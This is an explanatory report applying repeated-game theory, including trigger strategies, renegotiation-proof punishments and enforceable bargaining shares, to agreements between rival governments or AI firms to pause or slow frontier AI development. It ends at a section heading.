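# Self-enforcing AI safety agreements between unequal parties

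## The two problems an AI safety agreement must solve without an enforcer

A self-enforcing AI safety agreement is a deal to slow or limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence that each party keeps because it gains more by complying than by cheating. Such deals matter when no one can force the parties to comply. No court can compel the United States or China to stop training a model, and rival companies that promise each other restraint have no ready enforcer either. Scholars of international relations have studied the same problem for decades in arms control, trade and environmental treaties.

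The case for a deal starts from a mismatch between who gains from speed and who bears the danger. The company that builds the more capable system first collects the profits, and its government may gain a military advantage. If the system escapes human control, or someone uses it to make a biological weapon, the harm reaches the rival too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each profit from their own capabilities, while a disaster would end the profits of both. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing, which means deliberately holding development back, is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. In weighing a disaster, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they ignore much of the danger to everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race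 and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can replace human thinking in most work) even though reaching it has negative expected value.

The parties to an agreement can be developers, as here, states, or states that answer for their developers. Most proposals for a deal between the United States and China assume the third arrangement without saying so. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, explicitly assumes that countries guide their firms' choices and can always speed up by moving resources out of risk reduction. A government that cannot see what its companies are doing, or cannot bind them, may be unable to keep its promises. In September 2026 the United States agreed with China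 to open a dialogue on superintelligence, and six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on safety. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). Some scholars would include both states and companies in the same agreement. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards separating military from civilian systems.

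### Four payoffs and three games

Suppose two parties each choose between restraint and racing. A party's payoff is T if it cheats alone, C if both comply, R if both race and S if it complies alone. The numbers in the table come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of two rival governments that might pause frontier AI.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
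| **Party restrains itself** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Party races** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Gan calculates these values by assuming that each government assigns 1 to survival and a further 4 to full strategic control, and expects half of that control if both develop or both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither develops, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each government therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and a government that develops alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan has no evidence on how much governments value control and calls the figures illustrative, so they are useful for little beyond showing how the parts of the calculation fit together.

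With T > C > R > S, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both held back. An unenforced promise to hold back doesn't change this, because a party whose rival keeps the promise still does better by breaking it.

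People who call AI development an arms race usually have this game in mind, but two others fit the same table. In Deadlock, mutual racing beats mutual restraint (R > C), so the parties gain nothing jointly from an agreement. Gan's formula cannot produce Deadlock because it gives each side the same share of control in a race as under a pause. But a more confident leader might expect nine-tenths of the control from racing and put the danger of a mutual race at 20 per cent. On Gan's other figures, that leader gets 2.88 from the race and 2.5 from restraint, and would need about 61 per cent of the control under a pause to prefer it.

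The other game is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here C > T, so restraint is the best response to restraint, but racing is still the best response to racing. Gan's example becomes a trust dilemma if the danger from a lone racer rises from 20 to 35 per cent and nothing else changes, because T then falls to 2.45, just under C. Neither side then wants to cheat on a rival it trusts, but either may still race if it fears the other will.

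### The Manhattan Trap and its premise

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known argument that superintelligence should be classed as a stag hunt. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and the title refers to calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind those calls, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then use the same assumptions to argue against such a programme.

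If winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage, a rival that sees this coming has reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project finishes, so racing risks a great-power war. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to keep control. Even a controlled system would give its few operators enormous power at home, which in the American case endangers the democracy the project was meant to defend. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build such a system. Grace (2026) makes a similar objection to the arms-race story in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writing that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

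In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both comply, 1 if both race, 2 if it alone cheats and 0 if it alone complies. (This reads the second player's payoff first in their printed table, because otherwise the table contradicts their definition of a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state expects to do better by complying if it thinks the chance of its rival complying is above one in nine. They therefore conclude that an agreement could work with verification that is far from perfect. Large data centres are hard to hide, and once leaders share an awareness of the danger, they write, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

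That result is lenient because the gap between 10 and 2 is so large. In the altered version of Gan's example, where C is 2.5 and T is 2.45, the game is still a stag hunt, but a state needs to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will comply before complying is the better choice. Weak verification is therefore enough only if the race is a trust dilemma and leaders see it as close to ruinous for everyone, themselves included.

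A state that doubts the danger, or expects to win safely, is in a different position. In a simple model by Abraham and colleagues, A is the value of reaching AGI first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the loss from the added danger, which both countries bear as soon as either accelerates. Two countries moving at the same speed each have an even chance of being first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected value, before subtracting c. If that gain exceeds c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they face a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so two countries that put c at 1 will race, while two that put it at 2 could hold back together.

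How likely disaster must be to make the race a stag hunt depends largely on how a leader compares disaster with victory. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of a world where nobody builds superintelligence at zero. If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt only when the chance of losing control is above 50 per cent. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, which is a useful corrective to arguments that consider only that outcome. But the worse that outcome is, the more confidence each side needs in the other.

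Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask instead how confident of victory a party must be for cheating to be worthwhile. They value a kept agreement at 1, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a party must expect at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If victory is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of winning is enough. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to other people than to a machine, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than their formula suggests.

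Katzke and Futerman's example shows how easily the premise can fail. Suppose Washington believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that cares only about survival would then build one. They reply that trust can lower the 20 per cent. It can, but a government that also wants the advantages of superintelligence may still build one even if it is sure China won't.

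Leaders' public statements do not settle which of these governments is in office. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, while President Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Ashley Gold contrasted his stance even with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but he also urged care with its "bad elements" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). Such remarks may be a negotiating posture, and he had agreed to the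 dialogue with Beijing. Still, one would not expect them from a leader who thinks the race is ruinous.

The two sides may be playing different games. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which the leading state prefers to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues expect the perceived cost of losing control to keep rising, which would bring more governments into the stag hunt. Even if that happens, an agreement that relies on shared fear alone would be vulnerable to every change of leader, so it is safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma and treat any shared fear as a bonus.

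### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, rivals who both want restraint still have to agree on what restraint means. Their payoff table has only one cooperative outcome, worth the same to both sides. A real pause could freeze capabilities, which suits the party in front, or let the other catch up first. It could divide computing power equally or in proportion to what each side already has. Both parties might prefer any of these to a race, but they would rank them differently.

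Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every attempt at cooperation involves two problems in sequence. He was objecting to scholars' habit of classifying each issue as one two-by-two game or another. The parties first face a bargaining problem, because several deals would each leave them better off than no deal, but they disagree about which to choose. Once they have chosen one, they face an enforcement problem, because each may gain in the short run by breaking it. The prisoner's dilemma represents enforcement reasonably well but bargaining poorly, because bargaining involves offers, refusals and bluffs about the least each side would accept.

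Bargaining comes before enforcement, but the parties think about enforcement while they bargain. Fearon observes that if they expect every possible deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A state may hold out for ever, or sign at once with no intention of complying. Serious talks therefore tend to occur where monitoring and enforcement look manageable, though a signature alone is weak evidence that they are.

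In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. In Gan's example, it is the mutual race, worth 1.0 to each government. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If two governments can share a total of 5 by pausing, and each would get 1 from racing, the solution is an equal split. Each government then gains 1.5, for a product of 2.25. A split of 3 and 2 would give gains of 2 and 1, for a product of 2.

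Bargaining power is whatever lets a party obtain a larger share. One source is having less to lose if talks fail. If the first government would get 2 from the race instead of 1, the Nash solution moves to 3 for it and 2 for its rival, even though the pause is worth no more than before. Another source is patience. A government that can wait through another year of failed talks has an advantage over one that needs a result before an election. The Nash solution does not account for whether the party with the smaller share will keep its side of the deal, so the need for enforcement can rule out a division that bargaining would otherwise produce.

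In the enforcement problem, the discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ = 0.9 and each period is a year, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today. When δ is near 1, future dealings strongly affect present choices, which political scientists call a long shadow of the future.

A trigger strategy is a plan to comply until you see the other side cheat and then to punish it, usually by returning to the race. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the punishment is permanent. If the two governments in Gan's example faced the same choice every year and both used the grim trigger, a cheater would get 3.2 instead of 2.5 until the other side responded, a one-off gain of 0.7. It would then get 1.0 instead of 2.5 every year after that, a yearly loss of 1.5. Whether that loss deters cheating depends on how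 much the cheater cares about later years and on whether the other side notices early enough for a return to racing to hurt the cheater.

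## When the threat of renewed racing keeps an agreement in force

Take two governments that have agreed to hold back and that both follow the grim trigger. A government that keeps the agreement for ever gets C this year, δC next year, δ²C the year after, and so on, and this series adds up to C/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets T this year. Its rival then races for good, the cheater's best answer is to race as well, and it gets R in every later year, which adds δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

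C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR.

The right-hand side equals T − δ(T − R), so the condition becomes δ(T − R) ≥ T − C, or

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a government gains from a year of cheating, and the denominator is how much its yearly payoff drops once its rival responds. With Gan's payoffs (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0), the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so each government could value next year's payoff at only a third of this year's and still comply. A government gains nothing by waiting to cheat, because it faces the same comparison every year. The fourth payoff, S = 0.6, doesn't affect this threshold, but it matters when the victim of cheating has to decide whether to race.

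Thresholds this low are also common in laboratory experiments. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.35, far below the experiment's δ of 0.8.

Under Gan's assumptions about control, danger and cost, the temptation to cheat, T − C, is 0.7. A party that races alone takes the other half of the control, worth 2, and keeps it with a probability of 0.8, for an expected gain of 1.6. It loses 0.3 because catastrophe is ten percentage points more likely, and 0.6 because developing costs more than pausing. The yearly loss from a return to racing, C − R, is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the extra danger and 0.6 from the cost of development.

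The value of full control is the least certain of these inputs. If it is 10 instead of 4, the threshold for δ rises to 0.54, and as it grows without limit, the threshold approaches 0.7. At δ = 0.9, a government would therefore comply however much it valued control, provided its rival responds within the year.

That proviso matters because the "year" in this calculation stands for the time between the first act of cheating and the rival's response. The shorter that time is, the closer δ is to 1 and the less the temptation counts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is the limiting case, two firms watch each other continuously and can change speed at any moment, so a firm that speeds up gets no head start. As long as racing is a credible punishment, a grim trigger sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing together forever to racing together forever, regardless of T.

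Both governments must clear the threshold, and each must believe that the other does. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) examines how confident each party must be and finds that a patient party needs less confidence, since it has more to lose if the agreement collapses. In Gan's example, a government that complies for a year with a rival that is racing loses R − S, or 0.4. Against a rival that follows the grim trigger, complying for ever is worth 12.8 more than cheating if δ = 0.9, but only 0.8 more if δ = 0.5. A government with δ = 0.9 should therefore try the agreement if it sees even a 3 per cent chance that its rival is sincere, while one with δ = 0.5 needs a one-in-three chance. Both figures hold only if a year of unreturned restraint does no lasting damage.

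### Many possible agreements, and the race as well

The condition so far concerns one agreement, in which both sides always hold back. The folk theorem covers many more agreements in games that repeat without end. It applies to any average payoffs that the parties could reach together and that give each of them more than it gets in a stable outcome of the game played once. If δ is close enough to 1, there are strategies that deliver those payoffs and that no party wants to abandon at any point, even after someone has cheated. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which everyone follows the agreed pattern and a departure triggers permanent punishment.

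In Gan's example, racing is the stable outcome when the game is played once, and it is worth 1.0 to each side. If the game is repeated, the threat of returning to the race could let two sufficiently patient governments sustain a permanent pause worth 2.5 to each. They could also sustain a deal in which both pause for three years out of four and one of them advances alone in the fourth. That deal averages about 2.7 for the favoured government and 2.0 for the other, so both still do better than in a race.

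The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) stresses the difference between what can be an equilibrium and what players will actually reach, and *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls the lack of an explanation for how an outcome is selected a weakness. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the parties are, because neither gains by holding back if each expects the other to race whatever happens.

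In a case that Fudenberg and Koh work through, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows down until the rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently, which both prefer to racing. If the rival races throughout, the firm that slowed ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects this. A treaty does not itself bind such rivals, but negotiating one lets them settle which outcome to expect and what will count as cheating.

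### Shorter punishments

Permanent racing is a drastic answer to one violation, and milder responses can often do the same work. Tit-for-tat, the best known, means complying at first and then copying whatever the other side did last. A party can also answer cheating with a fixed spell of racing and then return to the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, compliance pays at these values of δ:

| Response to cheating | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
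|---|---|
| Race for ever (grim trigger) | 0.32 |
| Race for two years, then return | 0.35 |
| Copy the other side's last move (tit-for-tat) | 0.37 |
| Race for one year, then return | 0.47 |

Fixed periods of racing deter cheating because each year of racing lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.5, roughly twice what it gained by cheating. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, one year is more than enough. Deterring a government that cared about almost nothing except control would take about three years, because its yearly gain from cheating would be more than double its yearly loss from a race.

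Tit-for-tat has a flaw that the table doesn't show. Suppose one side cheats once and both then follow the rule exactly. The victim races while the cheater complies, then the cheater races while the victim complies, and they alternate forever. Each averages about 1.9 a year instead of the 2.5 it would get if the victim overlooked the violation. The victim prefers alternating to overlooking it only if δ is below 0.37, the same range in which tit-for-tat fails to deter cheating. Above 0.37 the threat would deter cheating, but a victim that looked ahead wouldn't carry it out. A fixed period of mutual racing avoids this problem, because neither side gains by stopping while the other races.

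### Whether the victim would race

A threat to race deters only if the victim would rather race than wait, which requires R to exceed S. Gan works through this choice after a breakout, a secret advance that the agreement forbids. Once the victim detects the breakout, it can restart its own programme or stay paused. Restarting recovers a half share of control, worth 2, and the victim has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs, and the higher risk of catastrophe reduces the value the victim places on survival by 0.2. The benefit of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the victim restarts.

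The margin shrinks as a two-sided race grows more dangerous. If the risk from racing alone stays at 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the threat stops being credible once the risk from a mutual race passes about 53 per cent. Gan also applies the test to a harsher scenario, whose main inputs come from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In this scenario, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The control that a victim could recover is then worth only 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, and because the follower can work this out, no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk,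 the threat is credible from the first day, but both sides gain less from the pause.

So the danger that makes a pause most valuable can also remove the threat that protects it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, permanent racing also stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is high, but pacing then survives without any threat. Their hazard depends only on the most advanced system in the world, so a firm that races alone faces the same danger as two firms racing together, and a high hazard deters it from cheating. In Gan's game, a second racer adds to the danger, so breaking the agreement can be fairly safe for the cheater while racing in response is close to suicidal for the victim. Negotiators would therefore want to know how much of the danger comes from having two racers, rather than one very advanced system, before they relied on a threat to restart.

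Another possible punishment is an airstrike. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, has urged governments to be ready to bomb a rogue data centre. Like a threat to resume racing, a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state is credible only if the victim of a violation would prefer carrying it out to doing nothing.

### The temptation to forgive

Even a victim that would rather race than wait can also overlook the violation and carry on with the agreement. After the cheating ends, permanent racing gives each government 1.0 a year, while a restored agreement gives each 2.5. The cheater will propose a fresh start, and the victim has good reason to accept. But a government that expects forgiveness will cheat, since it gets 3.2 in the year it cheats and 2.5 in every year after.

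Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to all grim punishments. They found it inconsistent to suppose that parties able to sustain cooperation would abandon it for ever over one lapse, since parties who can negotiate a good agreement at the start can presumably negotiate their way back to it. They therefore proposed a stricter test. An agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes a path that both parties like less than another path it provides for. The grim trigger fails this test because both sides prefer the original pause to an endless race. A fixed period of mutual racing fails for the same reason, though the parties have less to gain by cutting it short.

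The remedy is a punishment that hurts the cheater and benefits the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater does penance by complying alone while the victim races, and then both return to the agreement. In Gan's example, the victim gets 3.2 during the year of penance, more than the 2.5 from forgiving, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The cheater gets 0.6 that year. It could get 1.0 by refusing and racing, but the penance would then start again the next year, so accepting is better if δ is at least 0.21. Deterring the original violation requires a δ of at least 0.37, which is only slightly higher than the grim trigger's threshold. Unlike the grim trigger, penance can also deter a rival that expects renegotiation.

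*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) had already shown that cooperation can survive renegotiation, and *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) generalised the finding to other games. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) then proved that almost every two-player game has a renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes none of the possible gains, if the players are patient enough. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. For two powers, then, the prospect of forgiveness doesn't rule out a full pause, but it does change which punishments the treaty should include.

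Penance is harder to arrange in AI than in the payoff matrix. The cheater would have to stay paused, under inspection, while the victim ran the training that the victim had forgone. A proud government may refuse, and a government that has just been caught cheating is hard to trust. The cheater also keeps what it learned. If a year of racing takes the victim well past the old frontier, the parties will return to a different agreement, with a different party in the lead.

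The difficulty grows with the number of parties, as the economist Scott Barrett found for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) modelled a treaty as a repeated game whose punishments must survive renegotiation. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) used this idea to explain why only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, and why that number varies by problem.

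A small example from his model shows why. Suppose a country that restrains itself loses 3 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If four countries all restrain themselves, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. Now suppose one cheats and then does penance by restraining itself alone while the other three do not. Those three get 1 each, the same as they would get by forgiving the cheater and resuming cooperation, so they have no reason to forgive. With five countries, full cooperation is worth 2 each, but the punishers still get only 1, so they would rather forgive. Every country knows this, and the agreement fails even if all five are extremely patient. The more countries stand to gain by cooperating, the more they lose by suspending cooperation to punish one cheater.

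An agreement between the United States and China would avoid most of this, but an agreement among a dozen states with advanced AI programmes might not. Barrett adds that staying out of a treaty does at least as much damage as signing and cheating, so a punishment strong enough to stop countries from staying out will also stop them from cheating. He contrasts the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that do not join, with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no such restriction. An AI agreement that relied only on the threat of renewed racing would resemble Kyoto in one respect, since that threat does little to deter a country that never stopped racing.

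### If the race is run only once

The most serious objection to this approach is that an AI race may end before anyone can carry out these punishments. Arms control and trade go on for decades, but a race to superintelligence might end on a particular day, with one side in charge or nobody left to retaliate.

The simplest version of the game has a known final round. Both sides race in that round because no punishment can follow. In the round before, each side knows that the other will race next whatever happens, so the threat of racing deters neither side and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) shows that racing in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the argument fails when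 there is no last round, because it has to start from one.

Some proposed AI agreements include an end date. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The restart need not be the final round if the two countries have agreed on how to proceed afterwards, because they would still have something to lose. But if an unrestricted race were due to begin in 2040, each would have reason to start early.

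*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) avoids the unravelling by assuming that each player chooses one probability of following the grim trigger and applies it in every round. A player therefore cannot cooperate perfectly until the last round and cheat only then. Under this assumption, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the grim trigger sustains cooperation in any game of three or more rounds. The assumption may describe people with settled habits, but it is less likely to fit a government whose staff can plan around a known end date.

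More realistically, the parties do not know when the race will end. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated AI races, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round the race stops with a probability of 0.2. A chance of stopping reduces the weight a government gives the future, just as impatience does. If a government would otherwise weigh next year at 0.9 and sees an 80 per cent chance that the rivalry will last another year, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At Gan's threshold of 0.32, the agreement survives as long as the chance of the race ending in any given year is below about 65 per cent. For a government that cares almost only about control, that chance must be below 22 per cent.

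Catastrophe can also end the game, and racing makes catastrophe more likely. If each year's risk in Gan's example also eliminates all later payoffs, the threshold rises only from 0.318 to 0.322. The agreement is worth less because the expected future is shorter, but cheating would shorten that future further.

A steady chance of ending is thus no great threat to an agreement, but a chance that everyone expects to rise is much worse. If both governments can foresee a year in which superintelligence will be so close that δ falls below the threshold, they will expect cheating in that year, and it becomes the final round from which the agreement unravels. The agreement is therefore more stable when governments are unsure of the timing than when they have confident forecasts of a date.

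The worst case is a cheater that wins outright before its rival can respond. Gan assumes something like this. His game covers a single round of decisions between two reviews of the agreement, and a breakout that goes undetected for too long is final, with no later chance to punish it. In the repeated game, let p be the chance that the response comes in time, and suppose that a cheater who escapes it keeps T for ever. The condition becomes

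δ × p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If p is below 0.32, the agreement fails however patient the parties are. Gan's single round has no discounting, and a breakout there stops being worthwhile at the same 32 per cent chance of timely detection. At δ = 0.9 the parties could tolerate about a 65 per cent chance that a breakout succeeds. That figure is generous because it treats outright victory as one good year repeated, and victory should be worth more. If the winner gets 5 a year, Gan's full value for survival and control, the tolerable chance falls to about 36 per cent.

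A lead can also last without ending the contest. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their internal models for a fixed time before release, a cheater builds a lead that its rival never closes, even after both race at full speed. The rival's return to racing still punishes the cheater, but the lead gives the cheater higher profits until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore holds only if the delay before release is short enough.

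A breakout in AI may not be decisive, though the objection suggests it would be. In Gan's simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the scheduled restart. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. These assumptions heavily favour the leader. Under them, even an unanswered breakout matters only if the follower can turn its temporary lead into a permanent advantage, for example through a successful attack.

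Where a decisive lead is possible, the parties can try to keep each step too small to produce one. Suppose they replace one annual review with twelve monthly ones. A party that cheats for a month gains about 0.06 instead of 0.7, but still loses 1.5 in the year of racing that follows. More importantly, it can get only a month ahead before the next check. Gan thinks repeated renewal could make agreement easier, though his model does not include it. The checks must detect the cheating, since twelve inspections that miss a hidden data centre are no better than one. The steps must also stop short of any single advance that would be decisive by itself, because the other party could not punish it later.

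The other answer is for the victim to respond before the lead becomes decisive. The response window is the time after a breakout during which responding still helps, and in Gan's model it narrows as computing power grows. A threat to restart racing within that window does not depend on a long future, only on the victim's ability to restore the contest before it is decided.

A race can stop without a treaty even if it never repeats. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they stop and cannot start again. Beyond a certain level of danger, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, no equilibrium goes past that level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will also prefer stopping to taking on more risk for a bigger lead. This result depends on observation and on a danger high enough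 to outweigh the profit from going on alone. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. It becomes the only equilibrium if each firm also thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop.

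## How enforcement limits the division of the gains

So far both governments have received the same payoff from a kept agreement, so a single threshold for δ covered both. Unequal parties rarely settle on equal terms. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, notes that the division of gains in an international agreement has to reflect the parties' bargaining power and also remove any incentive to defect. These requirements can conflict, because a party with little bargaining power may accept a share so small that it would rather cheat.

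### The smallest share that keeps a party in

In Fearon's model of enforcement, two states share a gain of 1 per unit of time while both comply, with z going to state 1 and 1 − z to state 2. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a, which is greater than 1, for a time Δ (the detection lag) before its rival can notice and respond. When both race, they lose c1 and c2 per unit of time, and the state that loses less has more bargaining power. Both states follow the grim trigger and discount the future at a rate r.

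Keeping the agreement for ever is worth z/r to state 1. If it cheats, it gets a for a time Δ and −c1 from then on, which is worth

(1/r)[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1e^(−rΔ)].

Compliance pays if z is at least as large as the expression in square brackets. Collecting the exponential terms gives e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c1), and taking logarithms gives rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)]. For state 2, 1 − z replaces z and c2 replaces c1. Both conditions must hold, so a deal is enforceable when

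rΔ ≤ min{ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)]}.

The formula is easier to read as a minimum share. Let δ stand for e^(−rΔ), the weight a party gives to payoffs one detection lag from now. Then party i complies only if

its share ≥ (1 − δ)a − δci.

This is the earlier threshold, δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), solved for C instead of δ. The minimum share rises with a larger temptation and falls with faster detection, more patience or a more damaging race.

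A party prefers any share above −ci to no deal, but it will keep the deal only if its share exceeds −ci by at least (1 − δ)(a + ci). It needs this extra amount because there is no outside enforcer. The amount shrinks as δ approaches 1 but never disappears. The two parties' minimum shares must sum to no more than 1, which requires δ ≥ (2a − 1)/(2a + c1 + c2). If δ is lower, at least one party will want to cheat under any division.

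### A worked division

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Fearon's. Both parties have a = 1.5. A race gives the strong party a payoff of −0.1 and the weak party −0.5. The Nash solution maximises (z + 0.1)(1 − z + 0.5), which peaks where the two parties gain equally over a race. Bargaining power alone gives the strong party 0.70 and the weak party 0.30, so each is 0.8 better off than in a race.

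| δ | Enforceable shares for the strong party | Nash solution among these |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.58 | 0.572 to 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.56 | 0.604 to 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | none | none |

At δ = 0.9, enforcement hardly limits the division. The weak party's minimum share is negative, so it would comply even if the strong party took everything. At δ = 0.58, the weak party needs at least 0.34, so it would not comply if it received the bargained share of 0.30. If the parties apply the Nash solution only to the enforceable divisions, which this report calls constrained Nash bargaining, the strong party gets 0.66 and the weak party gets 0.34, more than its bargaining power alone would bring. When δ is below about 0.556, no division is enforceable.

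The weak party reaches its limit first because it gains more by cheating. Under the Nash solution, both parties lose 0.8 a period if the agreement collapses. But cheating would raise the weak party's payoff from 0.30 to 1.5, a gain of 1.2, while the strong party would go from 0.70 to 1.5 and gain only 0.8. The weak party reaches its limit first whatever the costs of racing, provided both parties face the same a and divide the gains by the Nash solution.

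The example supports Fearon's finding that a state with low costs is more likely to be in a position where only agreements favouring it are enforceable. At δ = 0.58 an equal split fails, because the strong party needs at least 0.572 of the gains. Every enforceable division also gives it less than 0.70, so the strong party cannot use its full bargaining power.

A δ of 0.58 is low for two governments watching each other, since at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year it implies a detection lag of more than five years. But the same limits apply at much shorter lags if the response may come too late to matter. For example, a δ of 0.9 with a 64 per cent chance of a timely response has the same effect as a δ of 0.58.

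### When the strong party has more to gain by cheating

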